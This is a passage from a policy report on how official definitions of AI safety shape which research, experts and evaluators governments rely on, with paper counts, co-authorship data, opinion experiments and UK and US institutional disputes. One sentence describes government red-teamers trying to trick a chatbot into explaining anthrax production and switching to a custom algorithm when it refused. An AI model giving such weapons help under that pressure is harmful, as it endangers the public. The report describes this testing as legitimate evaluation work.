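By contrast, 883 of the ethics papers study fairness in how AI systems allocate opportunities and resources, the topic closest to the employer's hiring tool. Conference research therefore covers discrimination more than biological weapons, nearly the reverse of AISI's priorities.

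The figure of 28 probably understates the work on catastrophic risk. Silva and Oduro's model gave each paper one main topic, so a paper testing whether attacks can make a chatbot explain how to make a weapon could count as red teaming rather than catastrophic risk. Safety researchers also publish much of their work elsewhere. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to add preprints from laboratories and individual researchers to the safety papers they collected for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, because the field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Government institutes may also keep some results secret for national security.

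The growth of safety research also does not mean that more researchers fear extinction. In a survey described in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of AI researchers said they worried most about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. More chose malicious use (11%) or misinformation (9%).

The safety papers and the ethics papers differ in the evidence they use and in how often they mention harm to people. Automated metrics are scores that a computer calculates, such as the share of test questions a model gets right.

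| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Use automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Study people directly | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

A coding rule lowers the 11% figure for safety. An abstract that mentioned only "harmful content" or a catastrophic risk did not count as mentioning harm to people, so a paper about preventing an epidemic might not qualify. The rule makes sense for finding out who studies present harms, but the figure doesn't show that safety researchers are indifferent to people getting hurt.

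Most ethics papers also use automated metrics, so the safety and ethics papers' methods differ mainly in what else they use. An official rule that accepted only automated metrics would exclude about 6% of the safety papers and nearly a third of the ethics papers. Good Laboratory Practice had a similar but stronger effect on academic studies of bisphenol A.

### How far the definition produces the result

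Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, as research on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They took this definition from company frameworks because it governs which risks make a company act. A paper on social bias in a language model went into ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models. As they acknowledge, this partly guarantees that research on racism will fall outside safety. They therefore added three measures that they considered independent of the classification:

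- Race in safety papers: eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities.
- Vocabulary: of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the racial harm in the language of safety.
- Place of publication: 139 of the 254 appeared at the three ethics conferences and 30 at the four machine learning conferences, where most safety research appears.

The count of safety papers that mention race depends on the definition of safety, which had already moved most research on bias out of the safety group. Vocabulary and place of publication are better measures because neither depends on how a paper was classified. Several of the 254 papers found that measures to make language models less toxic harm users from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. Although safety measures had caused this harm, the papers presented it as a matter of ethics.

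These results support the claim that researchers usually treat racial harm as a subject outside safety, but they don't explain why. Authors may use the words that reviewers at their conference expect, and the ethics conferences exist partly to publish research on discrimination.

The choice of definition also affects how large safety research appears to be. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by the computer scientists Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, uses a broader definition of safety that includes robustness, or how well a system copes with unfamiliar conditions. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers that appeared in both studies. They had classified 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27% of their safety papers as safety. They had put most of the other safety papers in reliability or general machine learning. Estimates of the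 size of safety research therefore depend much more on the definition than estimates for ethics research do.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, although the 2025 papers from two of the largest, NeurIPS and ICML, were not yet available. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. They then mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of the remaining papers.

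One study found that 83.1% of collaborations were within AI safety or within AI ethics. Of the collaborations that included a safety researcher, 73.5% were between two safety researchers. The equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. These figures imply that the two communities had similar numbers of collaborations, so the separation is much stronger than random pairing would produce.

But 51% of the 4,564 authors had both safety and ethics keywords in their papers, while 27% had only safety keywords and 22% only ethics keywords. Roytburg and Miller do not explain clearly how the 83.1% treats the mixed group. If they assigned each person to the side where most of their work lay, many of the "safety researchers" in that figure had also written about ethics. However, the keywords probably exaggerate the overlap. "AI transparency" is a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics one,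 so a single phrase could give a paper a mixed score.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps of co-authorship separate researchers who had never worked together. Two co-authors are one step apart, and two people who share a co-author are two steps apart. The table gives the share of pairs connected within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
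|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels at random. Pairs of ethics researchers were even less likely to be connected than these mixed pairs, so part of the distance between the communities comes from loose connections within the ethics community. By seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and the average for pairs within a community was small enough to be due to chance.

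The 1% of authors with the most connections lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, which Roytburg and Miller interpret as a sign that contact between the fields is fragile. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels. Authors with many co-authors would connect almost any two groups in this network, so their role is weak evidence of anything particular to safety and ethics.

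Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, half from AI safety and half from AI ethics, and had a language model score how much each one discussed the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. They found no substantive engagement with the other field in 95.4% of the papers. Another 72 papers acknowledged it but kept to a separate agenda, 59 tried to connect the two fields, and 32 attacked the other side. Ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to attack.

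Open hostility was rare in research papers, at less than 1%. Silence about the other field's concerns is weak evidence of disdain, because a paper on fair lending has no obvious reason to mention loss of control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that both fields worry about opaque models, results that other researchers cannot reproduce, and weak governance.

### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

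In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of actual risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and replies to this view. People who share the editorial's view often argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* analyzes that argument step by step, including the claim that such talk leads politicians to write laws about future AI. It concludes that the argument is largely unsupported, because attention to present harms had not fallen and had sometimes grown. The analysis appeared in January 2025, before the British and American governments redefined their institutes.

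In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on the public in three online experiments in 2024. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and each person took part in only one experiment. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI threatening humanity, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

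The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not on this scale | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not on this scale | +0.12 |
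| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines clearly made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, the other three ratings should have fallen. Only the perceived impact of immediate harms fell, and only in May. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment found a small change in the opposite direction. But the June participants were all American, so there could still have been a real drop among the Britons who took part in May. No direct replication seems to have appeared since.

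In June, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. This fits with *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested different descriptions of AI risk on 1,063 people and concluded that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more than messages about extinction. Two of its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI, so they had a practical interest in finding out which messages work.

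The experiments provide little evidence about newspapers or parliaments. Participants answered soon after reading a few headlines, while the distraction argument is about months of coverage. A person can also rate every danger at eight out of ten, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time for new laws. Emma Hoes stated the conclusion more cautiously than the article's title, saying in a University of Zurich press release only that debate about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

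### Displacement or unequal growth

One field displaces another when its growth leaves the other smaller than it would otherwise have been. Displacement is easy to confuse with unequal growth, where one field simply grows faster than the other, because the slower field's share of the total can fall in both cases.

Several counts besides Silva and Oduro's show research on bias growing or holding steady. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues collected 692 papers on AI bias for *Whose fairness?* (2026) and found that annual output roughly tripled between 2021 and 2025. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology, has a much smaller sample. The clearest sign of a decline comes from companies. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from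 five AI companies and six American universities.

| Study | Research on ethics or bias | Research on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro, ten conferences | 318 papers in 2020, 1,213 in 2025 | 34 papers in 2020, 1,282 in 2025 |
| Shrestha and colleagues, bias papers from several databases | 53 papers in 2021, 156 in 2025 | Not counted |
| *From Interpretability to Control*, one workshop | 2 papers in 2021, 6 in 2026 | 0 papers in 2021, 9 in 2026 |
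| Strauss and colleagues, companies and universities | Falling attention at companies | Companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and testing |

The ten conferences accepted 9,424 more papers in 2025 than in 2023, and the increase in safety papers took only 12% of the added places, so safety papers did not simply displace ethics papers. But researchers' time and laboratory budgets are harder to expand, and a doctoral student who chooses interpretability will probably not also write a thesis on fairness.

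Some of the figures are consistent with safety research mildly displacing ethics research. Shrestha and colleagues counted 145 papers on bias in 2023 and 156 in 2025, so growth had nearly stopped while the conferences almost doubled in size. The share of ethics papers at the seven general conferences was probably about 3% in 2020, since many of that year's ethics papers appeared at the specialist conferences. It must then have risen before falling to 4.2% in 2025. But interest in fairness may have peaked for reasons unrelated to safety research, and nobody has followed individual researchers to see whether they moved from ethics to safety.

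The evidence about companies is stronger. Strauss and colleagues concluded that companies had largely left research on ethics and bias in language models to universities. After adjusting for shared authorship, they found only five company papers that mentioned advertising, marketing, hiring or recruitment in the title or abstract, compared with 16 from universities. They attribute this to commercial incentives and ideas about existential risk, and do not mention official definitions as a cause. Companies may also be doing some research that they don't publish. Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because the company kept more of its work secret.

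A third possibility is that researchers and companies have relabelled existing work. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's public communications, found that use of "safety" on the company's website rose fivefold in 2023 and 2024, and that the word came to cover related concerns such as risk and governance. Relabelling affects Silva and Oduro's count less, because their models assessed what each paper was about, not just its keywords.

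### Why the papers do not show the effect of an official definition

Safety research began growing before any government had an institute for it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the field, dates the growth to 2016 and partly credits the spread of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. The sharp rise after 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave researchers a popular and imperfect product to study. Research topics changed accordingly. The share of safety papers about understanding models fell from 56% in 2020 to 33% in 2025, when 60% were about testing, attacking or constraining them.

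Britain held the Bletchley summit and founded its AI safety institute only a year after ChatGPT's release, so their effects are hard to separate from ChatGPT's. Official attention may have encouraged some researchers to take up safety. But if mandates had been the main reason they did, one would expect more than 28 papers on the mandates' central subjects, even allowing for unpublished work.

The changes of 2025 came too late to explain the rise. AAAI and ICLR, two of the four machine learning conferences, had already chosen their 2025 papers, a third of the year's total, when Peter Kyle gave his speech in Munich. AISI's £27 million for alignment research could not have produced many papers by then either.

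None of these studies links papers to the grants that funded them, or compares researchers who lost eligibility when an official definition changed with similar researchers who kept it. The United States would be a good place for such a comparison because NIST stopped asking for expertise in fairness and the country accounts for 48.7% of the first-authored papers in Shrestha and colleagues' collection. Any effect would start to appear in papers from 2026, which Silva and Oduro left out because several conferences had not yet published them.

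## Who is treated as an expert, and who grants that standing

Researchers gain a say in what a government does about AI when ministers appoint them, committees call them as witnesses, funders pay them or companies let them test models. Publishing a paper is not enough on its own. An official definition of AI safety affects these choices because people look for experts on the problem it describes.

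### Competence, representation and delegated authority

People can justify having a say over AI by technical competence, representation or delegated authority. Technical competence means knowing how to do something relevant, such as getting a model to show abilities that its safeguards hide. Representation means speaking for the people who bear the harm. For example, a trade union official who can't program can still speak for warehouse workers monitored by software. Delegated authority means holding powers that an elected parliament granted and can take back, as ministers and regulators do.

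No single source of standing is enough, whether it is subject knowledge, a claim to represent people, or public office. A biologist can estimate how much a model would help a beginner grow a pathogen, but biology doesn't settle how much extra danger the public should accept. A campaign group may claim to speak for people who never chose it. A minister has the right to decide but may know so little about the subject that whoever wrote the briefing effectively makes the decision.

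To find out whether a frontier model helps with a pathogen, a government needs biologists, people skilled at questioning models, and staff with security clearance. It has no specific group to consult on behalf of the victims, since an epidemic could reach anyone. Wang makes a similar point about existential risk, where asking whose safety is at stake can seem irrelevant because all of humanity is in danger.

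The employer's hiring tool has identifiable victims who hold some of the evidence. Rejected applicants know what they submitted and how quickly they were rejected, and a union or equality charity can collect enough cases to suggest a pattern. A statistician still has to check that the pattern isn't chance. A government that defines safety as frontier risk therefore needs technical specialists more and groups that represent victims less. If its definition includes discrimination, it has a practical reason to listen to both. The frontier definition also weakens delegated authority a little, because much of the evidence about weapons is secret and most MPs can't check what officials tell ministers.

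### A community with its own beliefs, venues and funders

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how one group of experts gained its standing. It describes AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Those values come largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives priority to the distant future; and the study of existential risk, meaning dangers that could end humanity.

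The research began in 2022. Ahmed explained in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that the team started with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. They then analysed four parts of the community: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

The AI safety community's campus groups, publications, forums and funders reinforce one another. A computer science student might join a campus group, read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, take a job building language models and then follow safety research on the community's forums, where much of it appears without peer review. Philanthropies and wealthy people in the technology industry pay for much of this activity. According to Ahmed and colleagues, members work in companies, universities and policy organisations,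 which keeps their ideas in the public debate.

The community has also set up its own think tanks and polling organisations, whose surveys reach journalists and policymakers. Ahmed is critical of the community but does not think it has distorted such institutions. On Overthink, Ahmed said it uses them the way they were designed to be used, just as other interest groups long have.

The study describes selected sites and deliberately leaves out the AI ethics community, so it can't show that safety researchers are more closed, or more dependent on their funders, than ethics researchers. Because it started from one fund, it probably also overrepresents people close to effective altruism compared with those who came to safety through other fields, such as computer security.

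The researchers had their own connections too. Ahmed had held a position at the AI Now Institute, which later criticised AISI. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. According to Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, argued that a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in print. These connections may have affected which features of the community got attention, but they don't make the description wrong.

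In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, the legal scholar Frazier (2024) accepted that many members of the AI safety community came through effective altruism but objected to treating it as insular. Frazier argued that the community has no formal membership and draws people from many countries and disciplines, including some who build AI and would lose money if governments restricted it. Frazier also doubted its influence, because an open letter calling for a halt to AI development had attracted headlines without slowing that work.

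Frazier's doubt about influence was reasonable in May 2024 but is weaker now that California and New York have laws on catastrophic risk. Still, placing people in influential organisations is different from changing decisions, and the 2025 Munich press release left out one of the community's main concerns.

How a community formed affects how much weight its members' agreement deserves, though people can reach true conclusions through forums and private grants. If ten experts judged a risk independently, their agreement would be strong evidence. If they had read the same books, discussed the risk on the same forums and depended on the same few funders, a minister should give their agreement less weight. The same would be true of ten ethics researchers who trained together.

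Independent checks would reduce the problem, but they seem scarce. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28%. The test is also harsh, because other teams usually replicate a result after its paper appears, too late for the paper to cite them. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's problems by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

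Ahmed and colleagues found a community with clear shared values, but *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting, describes the same field as a space between fields, where the task itself is unsettled. Researchers make speculative dangers tangible through experiments, for example by building a small version of a risk or showing that a behaviour can occur at all. People with mixed credentials connect universities and companies. Employers have to describe the ideal candidate in job advertisements without knowing exactly what the work is.

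That last finding may help explain why AISI asks for experience with frontier models. If nobody can precisely define competence in a new field, the easiest substitute is having worked in the right places. Both accounts could be true, since a core group with firm beliefs can recruit people into a field whose methods are still vague.

### Paul Christiano's appointment at NIST

In 2024 the US government had to decide whether close ties to this community should count against an expert. Paul Christiano was a likely choice for a senior post at the new AI Safety Institute inside NIST. He had led OpenAI's team on aligning language models and helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. He had also started an organisation, now part of METR, that independently tested frontier models.

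VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over the appointment because they feared his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo reportedly chose him personally, and one source alleged that officials had rushed the hiring.

The evidence for a staff revolt is weak. VentureBeat relied on two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say whether they worked at NIST. Christiano, Raimondo and the institute's director had not commented when it published. A later report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, called the staff opposition "rumors". Neither report names anyone who resigned or shows how many people objected.

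Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, gave the main reply. President Biden's executive order had asked NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified" for that work. He reasoned from the order's definition of the task to the kind of expert who should do it. But Christiano's background was in computer science, so he was better qualified to find out what a model can do than to judge whether its advice on a pathogen would work.

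Kaushik also had some sympathy for the objectors. NIST is known for careful measurement, and evaluating hypothetical risks from general-purpose models was "uncharted territory" for it. He thought the Commerce Department's leaders were responsible for making sure appointments were consistent with NIST's methods, and that losing its best scientists over one post would be a shame.

The reported objection concerned Christiano's impartiality more than his competence. Believing that AI could cause a catastrophe is not a financial interest, and anyone who knows enough to run the institute's tests is likely to have an opinion. A specialist in hiring discrimination would also bring prior beliefs to a post on bias. Staff could still fairly ask whether the institute would report honestly if its tests found less danger than Christiano expected. Publishing the test methods would address that concern better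 than choosing someone without views.

A month later Raimondo appointed Christiano head of AI safety and named four other senior staff, calling them "the best in their fields". One of the four was Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford University, so the institute's leadership was not limited to people who build and test models.

In December 2023, lawmakers from both parties on the House science committee made a better-documented complaint. They wrote to NIST about its lack of transparency, because it had announced no competitive process for the institute's planned research grants. According to VentureBeat, they were concerned about a possible grant to RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism. An open competition lets outsiders see why one group of experts won, and lawmakers can demand one without taking a view on how likely a catastrophe is.

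### The invitations to Bletchley

Britain had faced a similar dispute over the guest list for the Bletchley summit in November 2023, which favoured people who had already worked on frontier AI. *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic* (2024) makes the case for the academics whom this emphasis overlooked. They had studied fairness, accountability and related subjects for years, although citizens might think that governments and companies were the first to consider how AI could serve society. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, had started three conferences on these subjects within a decade, and the journal *AI & Society* was more than thirty years old.

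These academics claimed technical competence. Kamala Harris, in her remark about deepfakes that week, made a claim on behalf of people affected by AI. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD 2023) appealed to delegated authority and urged MPs to pass laws. It also asked for AI safety to cover threats to democracy, reasoning that if AI eroded a society's democratic institutions, that society would lose the power to control frontier models. On that argument, protecting elections and public debate is part of preparing for loss of control.

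The government replied that other bodies would deal with the remaining harms. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, also defended the summit by telling MPs that it had secured a "landmark agreement" on testing models before release, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

The government needed the companies at the summit because only they could promise access to unreleased models. That doesn't explain why people who study discrimination had so little part in deciding what the tests would cover. Knowing how many people the definition shut out would require a record of who asked to attend and whom the government turned away.

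### How company access selects evaluators

The Bletchley agreement depended on the companies' consent, and AISI's access still does. Donelan confirmed that the government planned no AI bill for that session of Parliament.

A company that shares an unreleased model hands over valuable and possibly dangerous information, so it has good reasons to prefer testers who keep secrets, hold security clearance and report faults privately before publishing. Those testers gain experience that hardly anyone else can get, and officials look for that experience when they fill posts and panels. The company's choice of testers therefore influences whom the government later regards as an expert.

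Researchers who study a model's effects on job applicants are at a disadvantage in being recognized as experts, because they depend more on employers for information and their findings could help rejected applicants sue.

Nobody has to intend this outcome. The known disputes over access show that evaluators don't control the terms, but they don't show a company rejecting a tester for being critical. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had agreed to help the American institute with its guidelines and standards, while Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla had not. An institute in that position knows most about the companies that cooperate, which may not be the ones that most need checking.

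Governments can also interfere. The White House interrupted AISI's access in September 2026 so that US agencies could finish their own reviews first, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe. The interruption was not due to any fault in AISI's work.

In 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it deals with. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the committee asked for stronger governance and transparency in the technology department and the AI Safety Institute. In a November 2024 debate on the committee's report, a member of the Lords objected that the technology secretary wanted to treat technology companies like nation states, and doubted that private companies should be "on an equal footing with democratically elected Governments" (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative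 AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

People also move between the two sides. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In her letter, published by the House of Commons, Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government had assessed it and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him step back from certain decisions.

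The question matters for AI testing because Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to work with ARIA on new ways to verify claims about AI. If Clifford remained chair, someone paid by Anthropic would lead an agency that funds tools for checking Anthropic. Critics could reasonably ask for someone else to make ARIA's decisions, though the arrangement would not prove that those decisions were biased.

Evaluators accept these terms because the alternative may be no access. Faults are easier to fix if testers find them before release than if criminals find them afterwards, and AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through such testing, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Ministers make the same defence. One told MPs that AISI was among the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they released models, including Anthropic over its Mythos model,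 according to Westminster Brief. These benefits are a strong argument for the arrangement, but relying on it alone is harder to justify because a company can end it at any time.

Burnham's plan for independent verification could increase or reduce evaluators' dependence on AI companies. He told MPs that independent experts might work inside the AI laboratories, according to a transcript published by Byrne. An evaluator inside a company would see far more than an outsider who receives a finished model, but would depend on the company every day for information. The effect would depend largely on who pays such evaluators, who can dismiss them and whether they may publish without permission.

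### Who decides how much harm is acceptable

Parliament has started to ask for more of these decisions to return to elected politicians. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The committee, made up of 11 MPs from three parties, praised AISI's "invaluable work" but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

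Britain has no definition of acceptable harm and no risk thresholds. Suppose testers find that a model raises a beginner's chance of making a pathogen from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000. Measuring that increase takes technical competence, but whether to tolerate it depends on what the public is willing to risk. If the government sets no threshold, the company in practice makes that decision when it chooses to release the model.

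The MPs concluded that such decisions must rest with "Government, accountable to Parliament", and that researchers would inform them but not make them. The next two gaps, a lack of legal powers to access models and a lack of independent verification, would also affect who counts as an expert. With a legal right of access, the government could choose a tester the company would not have picked. Enforcement would be difficult, though, because most of the strongest models come from firms in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach.

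Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, had looked at AI and described different dangers. It started from people's rights to equality, privacy and a remedy when something goes wrong. The opening evidence of the two inquiries shows how each one's starting point affected its choice of witnesses.

| | Human rights committee | Business committee |
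|---|---|---|
| Report published | 14 September 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| Harms it stressed | Sexualised deepfakes, profiling of prisoners, unfair discipline at work, facial recognition | Cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, freely downloadable models |
| Early witnesses | An Ada Lovelace Institute specialist in law and policy; a further panel on how AI already affects rights | Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees; OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind; AISI and officials |

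The witness names come from a UK Parliament transcript and the business committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). They include only witnesses who appeared at or near the start, and the business committee also took written evidence, so the full range was wider. Each committee also has a standing remit that would have steered it towards certain witnesses however it understood safety.

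Even so, the two committees reached different conclusions about who should act. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that developers pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often can't identify the risks. It also found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates them. On this view, an employer who buys a biased hiring tool shouldn't carry all the blame, and a rejected applicant needs somewhere to complain. The business committee shares part of this concern, since the ten gaps it identified include liability and redress, and it proposes a framework of digital rights. But its list of who should inform the government's decisions on risk named research, innovation and academic institutions and left out groups that represent people harmed by AI.

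Requiring ministers to decide would not settle whom they listen to. When Burnham set out his principles to MPs on 30 November, he said they came from conversations with the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, and from AISI and other national leaders. These were natural people to ask because he was answering a question about cyberattacks and loss of control, but none of them was there to represent people AI had already harmed.

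## Should the official definition be narrow or broad

How ministers define AI safety partly determines whether they should consult people whom AI has already harmed. Some people reserve the term for catastrophic risks, others apply it to every harm from AI, and others advise critics of AI's present harms to avoid it. Each position combines testable claims with judgements about what matters most.

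### The case for a narrow definition

In March 2024 a committee that advised the White House discussed what AI safety should include. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, reported that some people in the industry thought the term was becoming too broad. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wanted different names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, thought people should simply name the danger they meant. Put in full, the argument for a narrow official definition has five premises:

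1. Preventing AI catastrophes takes scarce, specialised skills.
2. A body that must also deal with bias, privacy and jobs does that work less well.
3. A broad definition draws the work into partisan conflict.
4. Other bodies already deal with present harms.
5. Preventing catastrophes matters enough to deserve a body of its own, even if other harms then get less attention.

Without the last premise, the argument supports specialised bodies in general, and would justify one for discrimination just as well.

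Testing AI for dangerous capabilities takes specialised skills. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at AISI trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, and turning to a custom algorithm when it refused. Moving those four people to other work would be wasteful, but the institute could hire a statistician to test for bias without losing any of them. The two kinds of testing would therefore compete for money and managers' attention more than for staff.

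Research on government agencies gives some support to the claim about dilution. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) found that, across a broad set of US federal agencies, those with more programmes performed worse. Staff in such agencies may have to support and restrain the same organisations, which leaves them less sure how their work serves the agency's goals. A body that tested models for both weapons knowledge and bias would not have this problem, because both tests restrain developers. CAISI's 2025 remit covers few harms but does have the problem, because CAISI tests American companies' models and also defends those companies against foreign regulation.

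Under a broad definition, catastrophic risk might not be the subject that gets neglected. Biber argued in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) that agencies with several goals do worst on those that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable ones. Discrimination is harder to measure before release than weapons knowledge, so a broad institute might keep testing for weapons and neglect bias, much as AISI's first published tests left out effects on society. But preventing loss of control is also hard to measure and could be neglected in the same way.

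Specialisation also has drawbacks. The legal scholar Yoon-Ho Alex Lee (2019) wrote that an agency that puts a core mission first tends to give its other duties selective attention. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a mathematical model to examine reforms meant to sharpen each agency's focus after the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the American housing crash. In the model, unclear priorities harm performance, but one agency with competing missions can do better than two separate ones if the tasks need coordination. All this research predates the AI institutes, so it can only suggest what would happen to them.

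The third premise, about partisan conflict, looked stronger after 2025 than when people first raised it. One person at the 2024 meeting feared that AI safety would become a synonym for what conservatives call "woke AI". Google's Gemini model had recently depicted America's founding fathers as Black. A year later, NIST stopped asking consortium members for expertise in either fairness or AI safety. This could mean that the broad definition damaged the narrow work, or that the administration disliked both.

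Conflict over a definition may depend more on which harms it covers than on how many. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Albergotti that young people's mental health, fraud against older people and surveillance of workers all had some bipartisan support. But the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* calls emotional harm "a highly partisan issue". If informed people disagree about whether a subject is partisan, a government can't easily write a definition that avoids partisanship.

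Albergotti supported the fourth premise by comparing AI safety to workplace safety. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects workers from physical harm, and nobody expects it to prevent discrimination. But that works because another agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, enforces the law against discrimination at work. For AI, the premise holds better for legal rights than for testing. British regulators can act against a biased hiring tool, but Parliament's human rights committee found that no single body coordinates them, and ministers have not said that anyone other than AISI would test unreleased models for bias. A government could make the premise true by giving another body the money and access to run those tests.

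The fifth premise is a judgement about priorities. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who answered a question about dangers such as biometric surveillance by saying that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Few people would deny that extinction is worse than surveillance, but whether it should come first also depends on how likely it is and how much a government can do about it, both of which are disputed. Someone who accepts the high estimates has a reason to spend more on preventing catastrophes, but that is no reason to stop counting other harms as safety problems.

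Silva and Oduro reply that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. One of their examples is a deployed health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. Their counts of papers show that researchers seldom describe racial harm as a safety problem, but they don't show that the victims' identity is the reason. The example is still a problem for anyone who justifies a narrow definition by severity, because the American laws on catastrophic risk leave out smaller harms however many people suffer them.

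### Which meaning came first

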